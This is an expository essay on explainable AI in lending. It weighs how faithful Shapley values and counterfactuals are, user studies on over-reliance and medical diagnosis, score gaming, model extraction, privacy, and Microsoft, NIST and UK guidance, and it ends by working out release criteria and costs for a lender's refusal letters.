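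Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions for other people's records that the woman's prediction alone left possible. They prove that Shapley values are uninformative when the model could be a decision tree of any depth. Her Shapley values depend on the model's average prediction and on its predictions for records that share at least one exact value with hers. A deep enough tree can isolate every other applicant in a tiny region and predict anything there without changing her explanation. Weak counterfactuals are uninformative for a similar reason.

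Both kinds of explanation become informative once the tree's depth is limited. The lender's model has a limit, but it is high, because 500 trees of four questions each are equivalent to a single tree with up to 2,000 questions on a path. Post-hoc methods are most dependable for simple models, where they are least needed. For example, in an additive model with no pair terms, an input's Shapley value is the height of its curve at the applicant's value minus the curve's average height. An Explainable Boosting Machine already displays this number.

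### Is an approximate explanation good enough?

Rudin, quoted by Günther and colleagues, objects that post-hoc explanations can be "misleading and often wrong". A wrong explanation can be worse than none. If the lender blames the woman's card balances when the trees' output depended on something else, she may spend her savings paying off her cards and be refused again.

The usual reply is that an approximate explanation can still be useful, and this is persuasive for debugging. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* treats explanations as signals to use alongside other ways of testing a model. If an attribution suggests that the trees rely on the date of the application, an engineer can remove the date, retrain and see what changes. A false lead wastes some time but doesn't harm an applicant. Günther and colleagues likewise think the limits they prove may not matter much for debugging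 but are a problem in legal settings, where people expect reliable explanations.

Whether an approximation is good enough for a legal notice depends on the kind of error. A US notice lists the main reasons without amounts, so small numerical errors may not affect it. If a sampling method puts debt at 14 points and income at 6, each within 2 points of the true value, debt is certainly the larger factor. If the estimates are 10.5 and 9.5 with the same margin, the lender can't tell which is larger and needs a more exact calculation. Boetius and colleagues' method could help with neural networks, because it computes provable upper and lower bounds for each Shapley value and can narrow them until the order is clear. It can still take too long on large networks.

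A surrogate has no comparable margin of error. Even if a points table agrees with the trees on 95 percent of decisions, its reasons for a particular applicant could be wrong by any amount. In letters to applicants, the lender should therefore use attributions or counterfactuals calculated from the trees themselves, and only its engineers should use surrogates.

With these letters, a lender could keep a promise to give each applicant the main reasons and a change that would have led to approval, provided it also stated its method and comparison group. The letters wouldn't be enough to keep a promise that people will understand how the model makes decisions. Günther and colleagues extend their results to any finite number of explanations, so without a limit on the model's complexity, an auditor with 10,000 accurate letters still couldn't be sure how the model would treat the next applicant.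 An auditor with the points table could work that out by hand.

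## Are explanations worth their cost to the people who receive them?

Explanations usually do little to improve people's decisions when they can already see a model's output. In most experiments, an AI's recommendation improves their accuracy more than the reasons for it do, and convincing reasons sometimes lead them to accept bad advice. The woman with 13 points may have more to gain, because an explanation could be her only chance to notice a mistake in her record. But most experiments test people who use a model to make decisions, not the people it scores.

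### A bathroom worth $350,000

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people make better predictions with a model they can read. Across four experiments, 3,800 laypeople estimated apartment prices with a model's help. In the first, with 1,250 participants, some saw a formula that used only floor area and the number of bathrooms, and others saw one with eight inputs. Two more groups got the same predictions from a black box. Since the predictions for typical apartments were identical, any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

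People who saw the short formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. They were off by $132,000 on average, compared with $206,000 and $239,000 for the two black-box groups. People who saw the eight-input formula did worst, at $261,000, so seeing the formula helped only when it was short.

Understanding the short formula didn't make people follow the model more closely when that would have helped them. It may also have made them worse at catching a large mistake. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it badly overpriced a 726-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The groups that saw a formula priced this apartment at $1.38 million to $1.48 million on average. The black-box groups priced it at $1.25 million to $1.36 million, further from the model's inflated figure. The researchers had invented the apartment, so it had no true price. On a real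 apartment with two bathrooms, the groups didn't differ significantly.

Unfaithful explanations can't account for this, because the model calculated its prices with exactly that formula. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra detail distracted people from how odd the apartment was. The difference disappeared in a later experiment when a message pointed out the unusual apartments. It was also absent when participants made their own estimate before seeing the model. A lender could copy both measures cheaply by having loan officers record their own judgment before they see the score and by flagging applications that are unlike the training records.

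### Over-reliance

Over-reliance means accepting a model's output when it is wrong. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that studies could miss over-reliance when overall results were good. Earlier studies had found that explanations improved people's decisions, but in those studies the AI alone did better than people working with it. In one, people alone spotted fake hotel reviews 51 percent of the time, the AI 87 percent, and people with an explained AI 75 percent. When the AI is that much more accurate than people, anything that makes them defer to it, even a bad explanation, will raise their accuracy.

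Bansal and colleagues therefore picked tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered questions from a law school admission test. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 percent of the time and the AI 84 percent. People who saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence reached 89 percent. When the AI also highlighted the words that had influenced it most, accuracy was 88 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. Explanations written by human experts didn't produce a significant gain either.

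This flat average concealed two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the law school questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Suppose a loan officer reviews 100 recommendations, of which 84 are good. These figures are invented:

| | Recommendation only | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Good recommendations followed, out of 84 | 80 | 82 |
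| Bad recommendations overridden, out of 16 | 9 | 7 |
| Correct decisions | 89 | 89 |

The lender would see no change in overall accuracy, although the officer would accept two more bad recommendations. Whether the lender loses money depends on which decisions changed, because a default costs it ten times as much as a lost customer.

The exception was the book reviews, where the highlights made people about 5 percent more accurate when the AI was wrong. Most of the AI's mistakes there were obvious to people, who may have learned to distrust it. Over-reliance is probably a bigger danger when users can't judge the answer for themselves, as when a loan officer can't tell whether a borrower will default.

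People tended to like the explanations whether or not they helped. On the beer reviews, 70 percent of people who got expert-written explanations called the AI's assistance useful, compared with 57 percent of those who saw only its confidence. A developer that surveys its users could therefore get good ratings for explanations that don't improve their decisions.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) offers a reason for the lack of improvement. It reanalysed data on judging reviews and found that the explanations contained little useful information that people didn't already have. For example, someone reading a beer review can see the word "stale" without help. On a harder task, detecting deceptive texts, all three kinds of explanation it examined improved people's decisions. The lender could similarly check whether its explanations give loan officers useful information they don't already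 have. An explanation that repeats the card balance from the application form adds little, but one that points out a rare combination of inputs might be new to them.

### Trials with doctors

Later evidence is a little more favourable to explanations. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled studies from 27 articles in which people chose between set options. People helped by an AI with explanations did better than people with no AI (4,589 participants), but only slightly better than people who had the same kind of help without explanations (7,706 participants). Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains. The type of explanation made no significant difference, so there is little reason to expect counterfactuals to succeed where feature attributions have failed.

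Medical trials are a useful check because the participants are experts. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports that 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9 percent accuracy with an AI's diagnosis alone and 82.7 percent when the AI also explained it. This measure averages accuracy on melanomas and on harmless lesions, so the mix of cases doesn't affect it. The gain was 0.29 standard deviations, which researchers usually call small. With explanations, 34 dermatologists improved, 22 stayed the same and 20 got worse.

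The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 percent without AI to 87.7 percent with it. Adding a map of the image areas that most influenced the AI's output raised accuracy to 88.5 percent, but this further gain was not significant.

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest effect. In the study, 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 cases each. Some worked alone, and the others had one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, which is now an old model. Radiologists who read a step-by-step argument for the diagnosis were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those working alone, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or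 no explanation.

Part of this advantage may have come from better diagnoses. GPT-4 was right in 80 percent of cases when it wrote out its steps and 75 percent when it didn't. The advantage remained when Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for this difference. It was no longer statistically significant when they kept only cases where all three kinds of output were equally right or wrong, but that also removed many cases where the AI's help could have mattered.

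The remaining group received a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each. When the AI's top diagnosis was wrong, these radiologists followed it in 63 to 80 percent of cases, compared with about 25 to 31 percent in the other two groups. This happened even though doctors often make such lists themselves to avoid settling on an answer too early.

| Task | People compared | Effect of adding an explanation to the AI's answer |
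|---|---|---|
| Beer reviews | About 200 laypeople | −1 point, not significant |
| Melanoma | 76 dermatologists | +2.8 points |
| Brain scans | 35 neurosurgeons | +0.8 points, not significant |
| Radiology cases | Two groups from a trial of 101 radiologists | +7.2 points |

A language model's step-by-step argument may not describe how it reached its answer, but a radiologist can still benefit from it. If the argument mentions a shadow on the scan, she can look for it. This makes the argument useful as a second opinion, even if it would be useless to an auditor who wants to know what the model computed. A developer that promises faithful explanations therefore can't cite improved diagnoses as proof that its explanations are faithful.

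Few developers of medical AI seem to have run such tests. According to *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support*, 15 of 20 studies of imaging tools for use at the bedside or in small clinics didn't mention explainability. Two gave explanations to clinical users, and none checked whether those explanations changed a decision.

The experiments may also understate how much explanations can help people who learn from them over time. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) found that only 10 of 74 studies included conditions that gave people feedback on whether their decisions were right, and that none deliberately varied this feedback. Feedback might help people work out which explanations to distrust. Loan officers get little of it, because defaults may take a year or two to appear and rejected applicants never get the chance to repay.

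### Would people give up accuracy for an explanation?

Most members of the public say explanations are not worth their cost, at least when the choice is stark. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated how important it was for various AI systems to be explainable, even if the systems performed accurately. The average rating was about 3.7 on a scale from 1 to 5 in both countries. Ratings were highest for uses such as reviewing parole and lowest for organising photos. They were also higher when an AI was allocating something scarce, such as vaccines in a shortage.

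The researchers then asked people to choose between accuracy and explainability on a slider. One end stood for an AI that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable", and the other end for the reverse. People leaned towards accuracy on average, and slightly more so when the stakes were high, even though they had said explanations were most important in those situations.

This is weak evidence about real products, because hardly any developer faces such a choice. On tabular data, the accuracy gap is usually a percentage point or so, and the slider didn't measure whether people would give up one point for an explanation. Nussberger and colleagues also acknowledge that they defined accuracy as making fewer mistakes, which may have made it sound more attractive. Their participants were only imagining a system, and someone who has just been refused a loan might answer differently.

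Professionals who have to defend a model's results seem to value explanations more. For *Explainability Versus Accuracy of Machine Learning Models*, Hammann and Wouters (2025) asked 40 cost experts at a German carmaker which of three models they would use to estimate the cost of a design change: a lookup of similar past cars, a linear regression, or a boosted model. On the company's data, the boosted model's average error was 20 percent lower than the regression's and 37 percent lower than the lookup's.

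Each expert chose a model in 16 situations, picking the regression 47 percent of the time, the lookup method 27 percent and the boosted model only 26 percent. Explainability mattered more to them early in a project, when much about the car was uncertain, and when the estimate was far above the target cost. This makes sense because an expert who learns that a car is 20 percent over budget needs to know which parts to change, and a more exact figure wouldn't help much.

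The experts came from one company, and most knew little about machine learning. Hammann and Wouters measured which models the experts preferred, but not whether those preferences led to better cars or lower costs. Still, the results suggest that a company could pay for a more accurate model that its staff won't use.

### A "lethal prejudice"?

This preference for understandable models has led to an ethical dispute in medicine. The philosopher Alex John London argues that patients care more about whether something works than about whether their doctor knows why. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood how it relieved pain. Less accurate models put patients at risk, so London writes that "a blanket preference for simpler models is simply a lethal prejudice" unless there is firm evidence of some compensating benefit.

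Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, quote this passage and reply that an accurate model doesn't help a patient until a doctor acts on its output. Doctors may ignore a system they can't understand, or misread its output, so a less accurate model that they can understand could produce better results.

An interpretable model that detects fewer cases than a black box can still lead to more patients being treated if doctors act on its warnings often enough. Suppose 1,000 patients have a disease that their doctors would miss without help. A black box detects 900 of them and an interpretable model detects 880. If doctors act on 90 percent of the warnings from either system, the black box leads to treatment for 810 patients and the interpretable model for 792, which is 18 fewer. If doctors act on 95 percent of the interpretable model's warnings and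 still 90 percent of the black box's, the interpretable model leads to treatment for 836 patients, 26 more than the black box.

The experiments only partly support the idea that doctors would act on more of those warnings. The German cost experts preferred models they understood, which fits the claim that professionals may reject black boxes. But participants in Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' study didn't follow a readable model any more closely than an opaque one when following it would have helped. They were laypeople pricing apartments, so doctors may behave differently. The trials with dermatologists and radiologists found gains from explanations, but the explanations were of a black box, which London's argument doesn't rule out.

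London's argument also has weaknesses. It assumes that interpretable models are substantially less accurate, but in the intensive-care data covered earlier the gap was under one percentage point. The argument is more persuasive for scans, where neural networks have a larger advantage. The comparison with aspirin is also incomplete, because a doctor can prescribe aspirin on evidence that it helps patients in general, but a doctor reading an AI's diagnosis has to decide whether it is wrong about a particular patient. An explanation can help her decide, though it can also mislead her.

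None of these experiments gave doctors a choice between a more accurate black box and a less accurate interpretable model and then counted the patients each would have helped, which is the comparison in dispute. Until someone makes that comparison for a particular use, I think London is right that anyone who gives up accuracy should have to show what patients gain in return. Hatherley and colleagues are right that the comparison should measure how accurate the doctor and the system are together.

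### What the refused applicant gains

An applicant who is refused a loan can use an explanation to check whether the facts in it are true, challenge the decision, or change something before she applies again. If the lender tells her that a late payment counted against her and she has never paid late, she can have her record corrected. Accuracy tests don't measure these benefits, because she isn't trying to predict anything.

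A lender may lose money by sending letters that explain its refusals. Suppose it refuses 2,000 people a year, and each letter costs 10 dollars to produce and check. If 1 percent of the refusals result from mistakes that the letters reveal, 20 people get loans they should have had. At 500 dollars of profit per customer, the lender earns 10,000 dollars from them but spends 20,000 on letters. The letters could still be worth far more than 20,000 dollars to the 20 borrowers, which is a good reason for the law to require them.

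This calculation assumes that applicants can understand the letters. In *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, Nahar, Omar and colleagues (2026) gave 194 participants in a graduate software course about eight hours each to write explanations for a tool that screens people with diabetes for eye damage. The wording of the policy they had to follow made little difference. Stronger enforcement improved formal compliance, but most of the explanations still didn't suit the nurses and patients who would read them. The most common fault was writing for other developers. A lender should therefore budget for someone who knows its applicants and for testing the letters with them.

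Some of what people want is easy to provide. Nahar and colleagues note that people who use AI systems, when asked, tend to want to know that a model is involved, what data it uses and whether an outsider has audited it, rather than the technical details.

### Gaming the score

Explanations can also hurt the lender by showing applicants how to improve their scores without reducing their risk of default. In the points table, having eight or more credit lines and loans adds a point. An applicant with 10 points and nine credit lines could close two accounts she never uses, drop to 9 points and get the loan, even though she would be no more likely to repay it.

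Other changes are improvements. If she pays down her cards out of her income, she owes less and is probably a better risk, which isn't true if she borrows from her brother to clear them for a month. The lender's letter would be the same in either case, so the danger depends less on how much the letter explains than on how easy it is to manipulate the inputs to the lender's decision.

A counterfactual such as "20 percent card balances would have led to approval" gives her an exact target. A US notice that lists only "card balances" reveals less but is less useful to an honest applicant. The lender could monitor people who reapply after receiving a letter instead of making its letters vaguer. If 2.8 percent of borrowers with 9 points or less normally fall seriously behind, but 6 percent of successful reapplicants do, some of them are probably gaming the score. The lender can then replace the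 input they are exploiting.

### Copying the model

A competitor could submit many made-up applications, record the answers and train its own model to imitate them. Researchers call this a model extraction attack. Faithful explanations make it easier because each one reveals how the model treats a whole group of people. If a letter truthfully says "we refuse everyone with an income under $5,000", the competitor no longer needs to submit applications with incomes below that amount.

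Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025), in *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, propose a way to reveal less of a model when explaining its decisions. Their method applies to rule-based models, with rules such as "refuse if income is under $5,000". Suppose a lender uses that rule to refuse a 20-year-old applicant. The lender tells her that it refuses people who are 20 or younger and have an income under $5,000. This is true, since everybody who fits the description is refused, but a competitor learns nothing from it about people over 20.

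The software looks for the narrowest such description. It has to

minimise N(e), where e = the rule that applied + at most k extra conditions

Here N(e) is the number of people in the training records who fit the explanation e, and every condition added to the explanation must be true of the applicant. Suppose 1,200 past applicants had incomes under $5,000, and 60 of those were 20 or younger. The full rule would reveal the model's decision for all 1,200, but the narrower explanation, which adds the age condition, would reveal it for only 60. A simple version of the search, which adds the most restrictive condition at each step, usually takes less than a tenth of a second.

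Zhong and colleagues tested this on three credit datasets, including the one from Fair Isaac's contest, with up to three extra conditions. They let a simulated attacker make 2,000 queries. On two of the datasets, the attacker's copy generally matched the original less well with the narrow explanations than with the full rules, and sometimes hardly better than with no explanation. On the third, the protection was less noticeable. The method only slows an attacker down, because anyone with enough queries can copy a model from its decisions alone.

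They also tested explanations from LIME, the post-hoc method that fits a simple formula around one record. On the Fair Isaac data, about 20 percent of the people the model would have approved matched a LIME explanation of someone else's refusal, which never happened with the narrow explanations.

However, the lender's secrecy harms the applicant. A 20-year-old who reads that the lender refuses low earners aged 20 or younger may reapply after her birthday and be refused again, because her age never mattered. Zhong and colleagues point out that the lender could have split its rule into one for people up to 20 and one for people over 20 without changing any decision, and the explanation would then quote a rule exactly. Their point is logically correct but doesn't help her, and such an explanation is hard to reconcile with the US requirement that reasons describe the factors a lender actually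 considered.

I doubt most lenders need to accept this cost. Someone making 2,000 queries through loan applications would need 2,000 plausible identities with credit files. The threat is more serious for a company that gives instant insurance quotes online to anyone who fills in a form, though the company could limit how many quotes each visitor gets. If the secret matters only in a legal dispute, a court or regulator can examine the model in private.

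### Leaking other people's data

Some explanations reveal facts about the people in the training records. The risk is most direct when the explanation is a real case. If the lender shows the woman "the most similar applicant we approved", it gives her another customer's income, debts and payment history. In a small town, she might recognise that customer even without a name.

The curves of an additive model can leak information too. Suppose only one past borrower was over 90, and he defaulted. If the curve for age jumps upwards at 90, someone who knows he borrowed from the lender could guess that he defaulted. A points table with a few broad rows is safer, because each row usually summarises hundreds of people.

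The lender can reduce these risks and still give explanations. It can build a counterfactual by changing the applicant's own record instead of showing her someone else's, and it can merge any part of a curve that is based on only a few borrowers. Merging makes the model slightly less accurate for unusual applicants, but there was little data on them anyway.

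## How does an organisation keep the promise?

An organisation that promises to explain its decisions must decide who will write the explanations, who will check them and what happens if they are bad. Microsoft tried to settle this for its product teams in its Responsible AI Standard. The second version (Microsoft, 2022) splits the company's principles into goals and each goal into numbered requirements. Goal T1, "System intelligibility for decision making", comes closest to a promise of explainability. It applies to any AI system meant to inform decisions by or about people, which would include a credit model.

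### From policy to release

T1 has six requirements. Our lender could meet them as follows (Microsoft gives no numbers, so those below are invented):

1. Identify the people who will use the system's outputs to make decisions and the people those decisions are about. For the lender, these are its loan officers and its applicants.
2. Design the system so that both groups can understand its purpose, interpret its behaviour and stay aware of the danger of relying on it too much. The lender drafts its refusal letter and the screen its officers will see.
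3. Choose a way to test whether each group can interpret the outputs "reasonably well". The lender decides to show letters to 50 former applicants and ask them what counted against the person refused.
4. Set release criteria. At least 45 of the 50 must answer correctly.
5. Run the test, record the results before release and decide how often to repeat it.
6. If the system misses a criterion, consult the system's reviewers and write a plan for managing the gap until the team can close it.

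The lender could do all this and keep its 500 trees, because T1 doesn't require an interpretable model. Microsoft recommends its InterpretML toolkit for the second step, but the toolkit offers post-hoc methods as well as Explainable Boosting Machines.

A more serious weakness is that T1 requires teams to test whether people can interpret the outputs, but not whether the explanations are faithful. If the letter gave the woman's card balances as the reason for her refusal, but the trees' output depended on something else, all 50 readers could still understand the letter, and the lender would pass.

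The team that builds the system also chooses the test and sets the pass mark. It could decide that 30 correct answers out of 50 are enough. Under T1, the team has to consult reviewers only after missing a criterion, so a team that sets low criteria can avoid consulting them.

The sixth requirement lets a team respond to a failed test with a plan to close the gap. This can be reasonable if, for example, the lender has a loan officer telephone every refused applicant until the letters pass. But T1 sets no deadline for closing the gap and doesn't require the team to delay the system. Microsoft was stricter elsewhere in the same document. If evidence shows a system doesn't work for an intended use, the team must revise what it tells customers, and its options include closing the gap and discontinuing the system. For fairness, teams must document a target for the largest acceptable difference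 in performance between groups, but T1 has no comparable target for explanations.

### What became of T1

Microsoft has since rewritten the Standard, a change Mitchell (2026) reported on 2 September 2026 in *Microsoft revamps responsible AI rules amid agentic risks*. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), the new Standard has a Developer Chapter for AI the company builds and a Deployer Chapter for other companies' AI applications that it deploys. Some requirements always apply, while others apply only in particular scenarios, such as when an AI agent acts on a user's behalf.

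Microsoft doesn't mention T1 when it describes the two chapters. Some of T1's content remains in the Deployer Chapter, where teams design applications so that users interpret outputs correctly and don't rely on them inappropriately. Teams also record any remaining risk and their reasons for going ahead, which resembles T1's plan for unmet criteria. However, this chapter doesn't cover AI that Microsoft builds itself, and the passage on interpreting outputs is about users, which includes a loan officer using a credit model but not an applicant who is refused.

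Another part of the programme, Microsoft's review of what it calls Sensitive Uses, may give some protection to people subject to decisions. These uses include systems with a consequential effect on someone's "legal status or life opportunities", which presumably covers lending. Microsoft handled more than 450 such cases in the year to June 2026. Nearly 30 percent were custom systems for customers, and about 10 percent of those, or roughly 13 cases, were in financial services. Microsoft doesn't report how many of these reviews examined explanations.

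An outsider can't tell whether the Developer Chapter still contains T1's six steps, because Microsoft summarises the new requirements instead of listing them. In 2022, a customer could at least point to a numbered sentence and ask for the test results.

The company's priorities have also changed. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) focuses on systems that use tools and take actions, and on controls such as permissions and monitoring. These controls matter for an agent that sends emails, but they don't help a refused applicant understand the decision.

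In one of Microsoft's examples, the teams behind Ask Microsoft, an assistant on the company's website, automatically test whether its answers are based on source material and halt deployment if the results fall below a set level. This release criterion covers answers, but a lender could apply the same approach to its letters.

### British and American guidance

Public guidance fills some of the gaps in T1. In *Explaining decisions made with AI* (2020), the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, and the Alan Turing Institute, a national research institute, describe six kinds of information that an explanation can contain:

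- the reasons for the decision
- who is responsible for the system, and whom to contact for a human review
- what data the organisation used, and how
- what it did to make the decision fair
- how accurate, reliable and safe the system is
- what effects the system may have on individuals and society

The organisation decides which of these to put first, depending on the setting and what is at stake for the person. The woman who was refused would probably want the reasons first and then the name of someone who can look at her case again, though T1 doesn't require a team to give her that name.

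The British guidance also covers the choice of model, which T1 leaves open. It advises organisations to use a black-box model only if they have considered the risks beforehand and can add tools that explain its results well enough for the setting. The lender still has to judge whether those explanations are good enough.

*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), from the US standards agency NIST, is more abstract. Its first two principles are that a system should give evidence or reasons for its outputs, and that the intended audience should be able to understand them. The third, explanation accuracy, is that an explanation should correctly reflect how the system reached its output. This is the faithfulness requirement missing from T1. NIST treats it as separate from the accuracy of the decision, since a lender can accurately explain a bad decision.

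The fourth principle, knowledge limits, is that a system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for and when its confidence in its output is high enough. If the lender's records contain only three borrowers over 90, its model should refer a 93-year-old applicant to a loan officer instead of producing a confident score with a list of reasons.

NIST doesn't set pass marks or say who should run the tests. Microsoft's 2022 procedure assigns the work, but it doesn't include a check that explanations reflect how the system actually reaches its outputs. The lender can combine the two by adding NIST's principles of explanation accuracy and knowledge limits to the release criteria in Microsoft's fourth step.

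### What companies do in practice

For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about fifty people at some thirty organisations. They found that explanations mostly served engineers, who used them to debug models, and seldom reached the people the models affected. Companies understandably started with debugging, where a rough explanation is often good enough.

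Practice has become more organised since then. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 field studies published between 2019 and August 2025. In studies published before 2022, staff often improvised explanations without guidance or support from their employers. Since 2023, more studies have described set goals, formal requirements and internal audits. In one, German practitioners said that regulation, customers' demands, risk management and their companies' ethics policies had contributed to these requirements. Designers and programme managers now often coordinate the work between engineers and users.

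This is good evidence that companies have more procedures, but weaker evidence that people get better explanations. Interviews were by far the most common method, used in 106 of the 161 studies, and only two studies ran controlled experiments. When interviewed, practitioners may describe the process their employer intends more readily than the one it follows. Deng and colleagues also found repeated reports of practitioners misreading or distrusting analyses of how their models worked.

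For *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2026) interviewed 20 people who build, use or oversee AI in finance, the lender's industry. They asked each person to rank accuracy, ease of understanding, compliance, cost and speed. Most treated accuracy and compliance as requirements a system had to meet before they considered anything else. Ease of understanding then determined whether colleagues would use it.

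One participant had worked on a credit model in Asia that used unusual inputs, such as how often customers logged in to the bank's app. When the participant showed the business team charts of Shapley values, nobody could follow them, because the team was used to regression coefficients. The participant had to sort the inputs by hand into those that raised the score, lowered it or had a more complicated effect. The bank evidently thought the model was worth this trouble, and it expanded its credit card base by 40 percent.

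Such a translation can lose information. A business manager who reads that an input has a "complicated" effect still doesn't know whether it helped or hurt a particular customer. Another participant's team had a language model put Shapley values into plain words, which is quicker, but the model could add a reason that isn't in the numbers. A third participant insisted on constant manual checking.

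### Who can write the letter?

The experiment by Nahar and colleagues, in which software students wrote explanations for an eye-screening tool, shows why a company shouldn't leave this to its engineers. The researchers judged that 88 percent of the solutions would probably make no sense to someone without expertise in machine learning. One participant printed a row of raw Shapley values for the pixels along the top edge of the image. In their self-assessments, participants often said they had complied with the policy when they plainly hadn't. This is a problem for any procedure, like T1, that lets a team assess its own explanations.

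The policy called for text that someone with eight years of schooling could read. The researchers checked this with a standard formula, the Flesch-Kincaid grade level:

grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

Only four of the explanations meant for patients passed, and no participant passed with both the patient's handout and the nurse's handbook.

The lender can use this formula as a quick first test. Suppose its letter reads: "We refused your loan for two main reasons. You have paid a bill late, and you owe too much on your cards. If you had owed one fifth of your card limits, we would have said yes." The letter has 37 words, 3 sentences and 40 syllables, so its grade is about 2. The sentence "Revolving utilisation exceeded the applicable threshold" has a grade of about 22.

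The formula only counts words, sentences and syllables, so a short letter with false reasons gets the same grade as one with true reasons. A short letter can also be confusing. The lender therefore still has to test its letters on real applicants and check the reasons against the model.

### Staff time and budgets

Nobody seems to have published how much money a company spends on explanations in a year, or how many hours its staff spend on them. Microsoft reports that more than 80 employees from over 30 teams helped rewrite its Standard, and that it reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features in a year. It doesn't report the hours or costs of either, and explanations would account for only part of the work.

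The most concrete figure is from the student experiment, where each participant worked for eight hours. At 100 dollars an hour, each set of explanations would have cost 800 dollars, and few were fit for patients. A professional team might do better because it could talk to nurses and patients, but those conversations would add to the cost.

Computing is probably a small part of what explanations cost most lenders. One of Evite and colleagues' interviewees reported no major costs from running explanations at a small scale, but another warned that searching for counterfactuals becomes very expensive with a large model. For tree models the size of the lender's, the calculations take minutes a year, so the lender would spend mainly on people.

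*Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (2026) argues that employees who receive an explanation need enough time to consider it, and that a human intermediary should convey it to the people affected. If a loan officer spends ten minutes on each of 2,000 refusals a year, that takes about 333 hours. If the lender doesn't set those hours aside, the officer will probably just accept the model's score.

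Even a formal requirement doesn't guarantee a budget for meeting it. Deng and colleagues describe companies in finance, recruitment and healthcare that officially required tests for unfair bias but rarely assigned anyone qualified to run them. The same could easily happen with explanations. An opaque model may also take longer to release. Evite and colleagues cite earlier research in which financial firms worried that getting complex models approved by their supervisors would be slow and expensive.

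### Stale reasons

An explanation can pass every test and later become false. Suppose the lender retrains its trees each January, but the program that writes its letters keeps calculating reasons from last year's trees. The letters would look the same as before, but they would give applicants the reasons the old model would have refused them.

The comparison group can go out of date as well. If the lender compares applicants with people who narrowly passed in 2024 and then raises its limit on acceptable risk, different people will narrowly pass in 2026, and the main reasons may change too.

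To prevent this, the lender should store the model version and the comparison group with every letter, and treat each retraining as a new release that must pass the tests again. T1 left the timing of repeat tests to each team. Microsoft's 2022 Standard required teams to update a system's general impact assessment at least once a year and when they added new uses, but didn't list retraining as a trigger. Deng and colleagues found that practitioners struggle to keep documentation current when models change quickly, and that it is often unclear whose job this is.

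Retraining can also let down an applicant whose letter was true when she got it. The woman reads that balances of 20 percent would have led to approval, spends five months paying down her cards and applies again. But the lender has retrained its model and now refuses her. It could avoid this by promising to honour the stated change for six months and keeping the old model to score people who return within that time. It would occasionally have to approve someone whom the new model scores as too risky, so it should weigh that cost before making the promise.

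### The lender sets its release criteria

The lender can now choose between the points table and the trees. It has promised to tell each refused applicant the two inputs that added most to her risk score and one change that would have led to approval. It can keep this promise with either model if the letters are correct.

The lender decides that no more than 1 percent of its letters may be wrong. It refuses 2,000 people a year, so it could still mislead up to 20 of them. A stricter limit would protect more people but require a bigger test.

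Before release, an analyst who didn't build the model takes a random sample of 300 letters written for past applicants. She recalculates each letter's two main reasons, using the method and comparison group stated in the promise, and runs the model with the suggested change to see whether the result is an approval. A letter is wrong if it fails either check. If 1 percent of all letters were wrong, the chance of finding no wrong letters in the sample would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. So if all 300 are correct, the lender can be about 95 percent confident that its error rate is below 1 percent.

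This test is strict enough to fail good systems. If only one letter in 1,000 were wrong, the lender would still find at least one mistake in 300 letters about a quarter of the time. It could instead check 473 letters and allow one mistake, which gives the same confidence but would fail that system only about 8 percent of the time. It mustn't keep drawing new samples of 300 until one is clean. After a failure, it should find and fix the cause, and record the failed test along with the new one.

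The yearly outside audit the lender promises covers 200 letters. Finding no errors in that sample would rule out only error rates above about 1.5 percent, so the audit can't replace the larger test.

The lender also keeps the reading test with 50 former applicants. If 45 or more understand the letter, the lender can be about 95 percent confident that more than 80 percent of similar people would understand it too. Both models have to pass both tests.

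### Pricing the choice

The lender then adds up the costs. It has already estimated that the points table would cost it 132,000 dollars a year in extra defaults and lost customers. The other figures below are invented and based on retraining once a year. They exclude costs that are the same for both models, such as printing the letters and testing them on readers.

| Yearly cost in dollars | Points table | 500 trees |
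|---|---|---|
| Extra defaults and lost customers | 132,000 | 0 |
| Credit experts' time to build the table | 5,000 | 0 |
| Validating the attribution method and comparison group | 0 | 30,000 |
| Recalculating the sample of letters | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Extra outside auditing | 0 | 15,000 |
| Maintaining the explanation software | 0 | 20,000 |
| Total | 138,000 | 70,000 |

On these figures, the lender should use the trees if their letters pass, because the trees would save it 68,000 dollars a year after the cost of the explanations.

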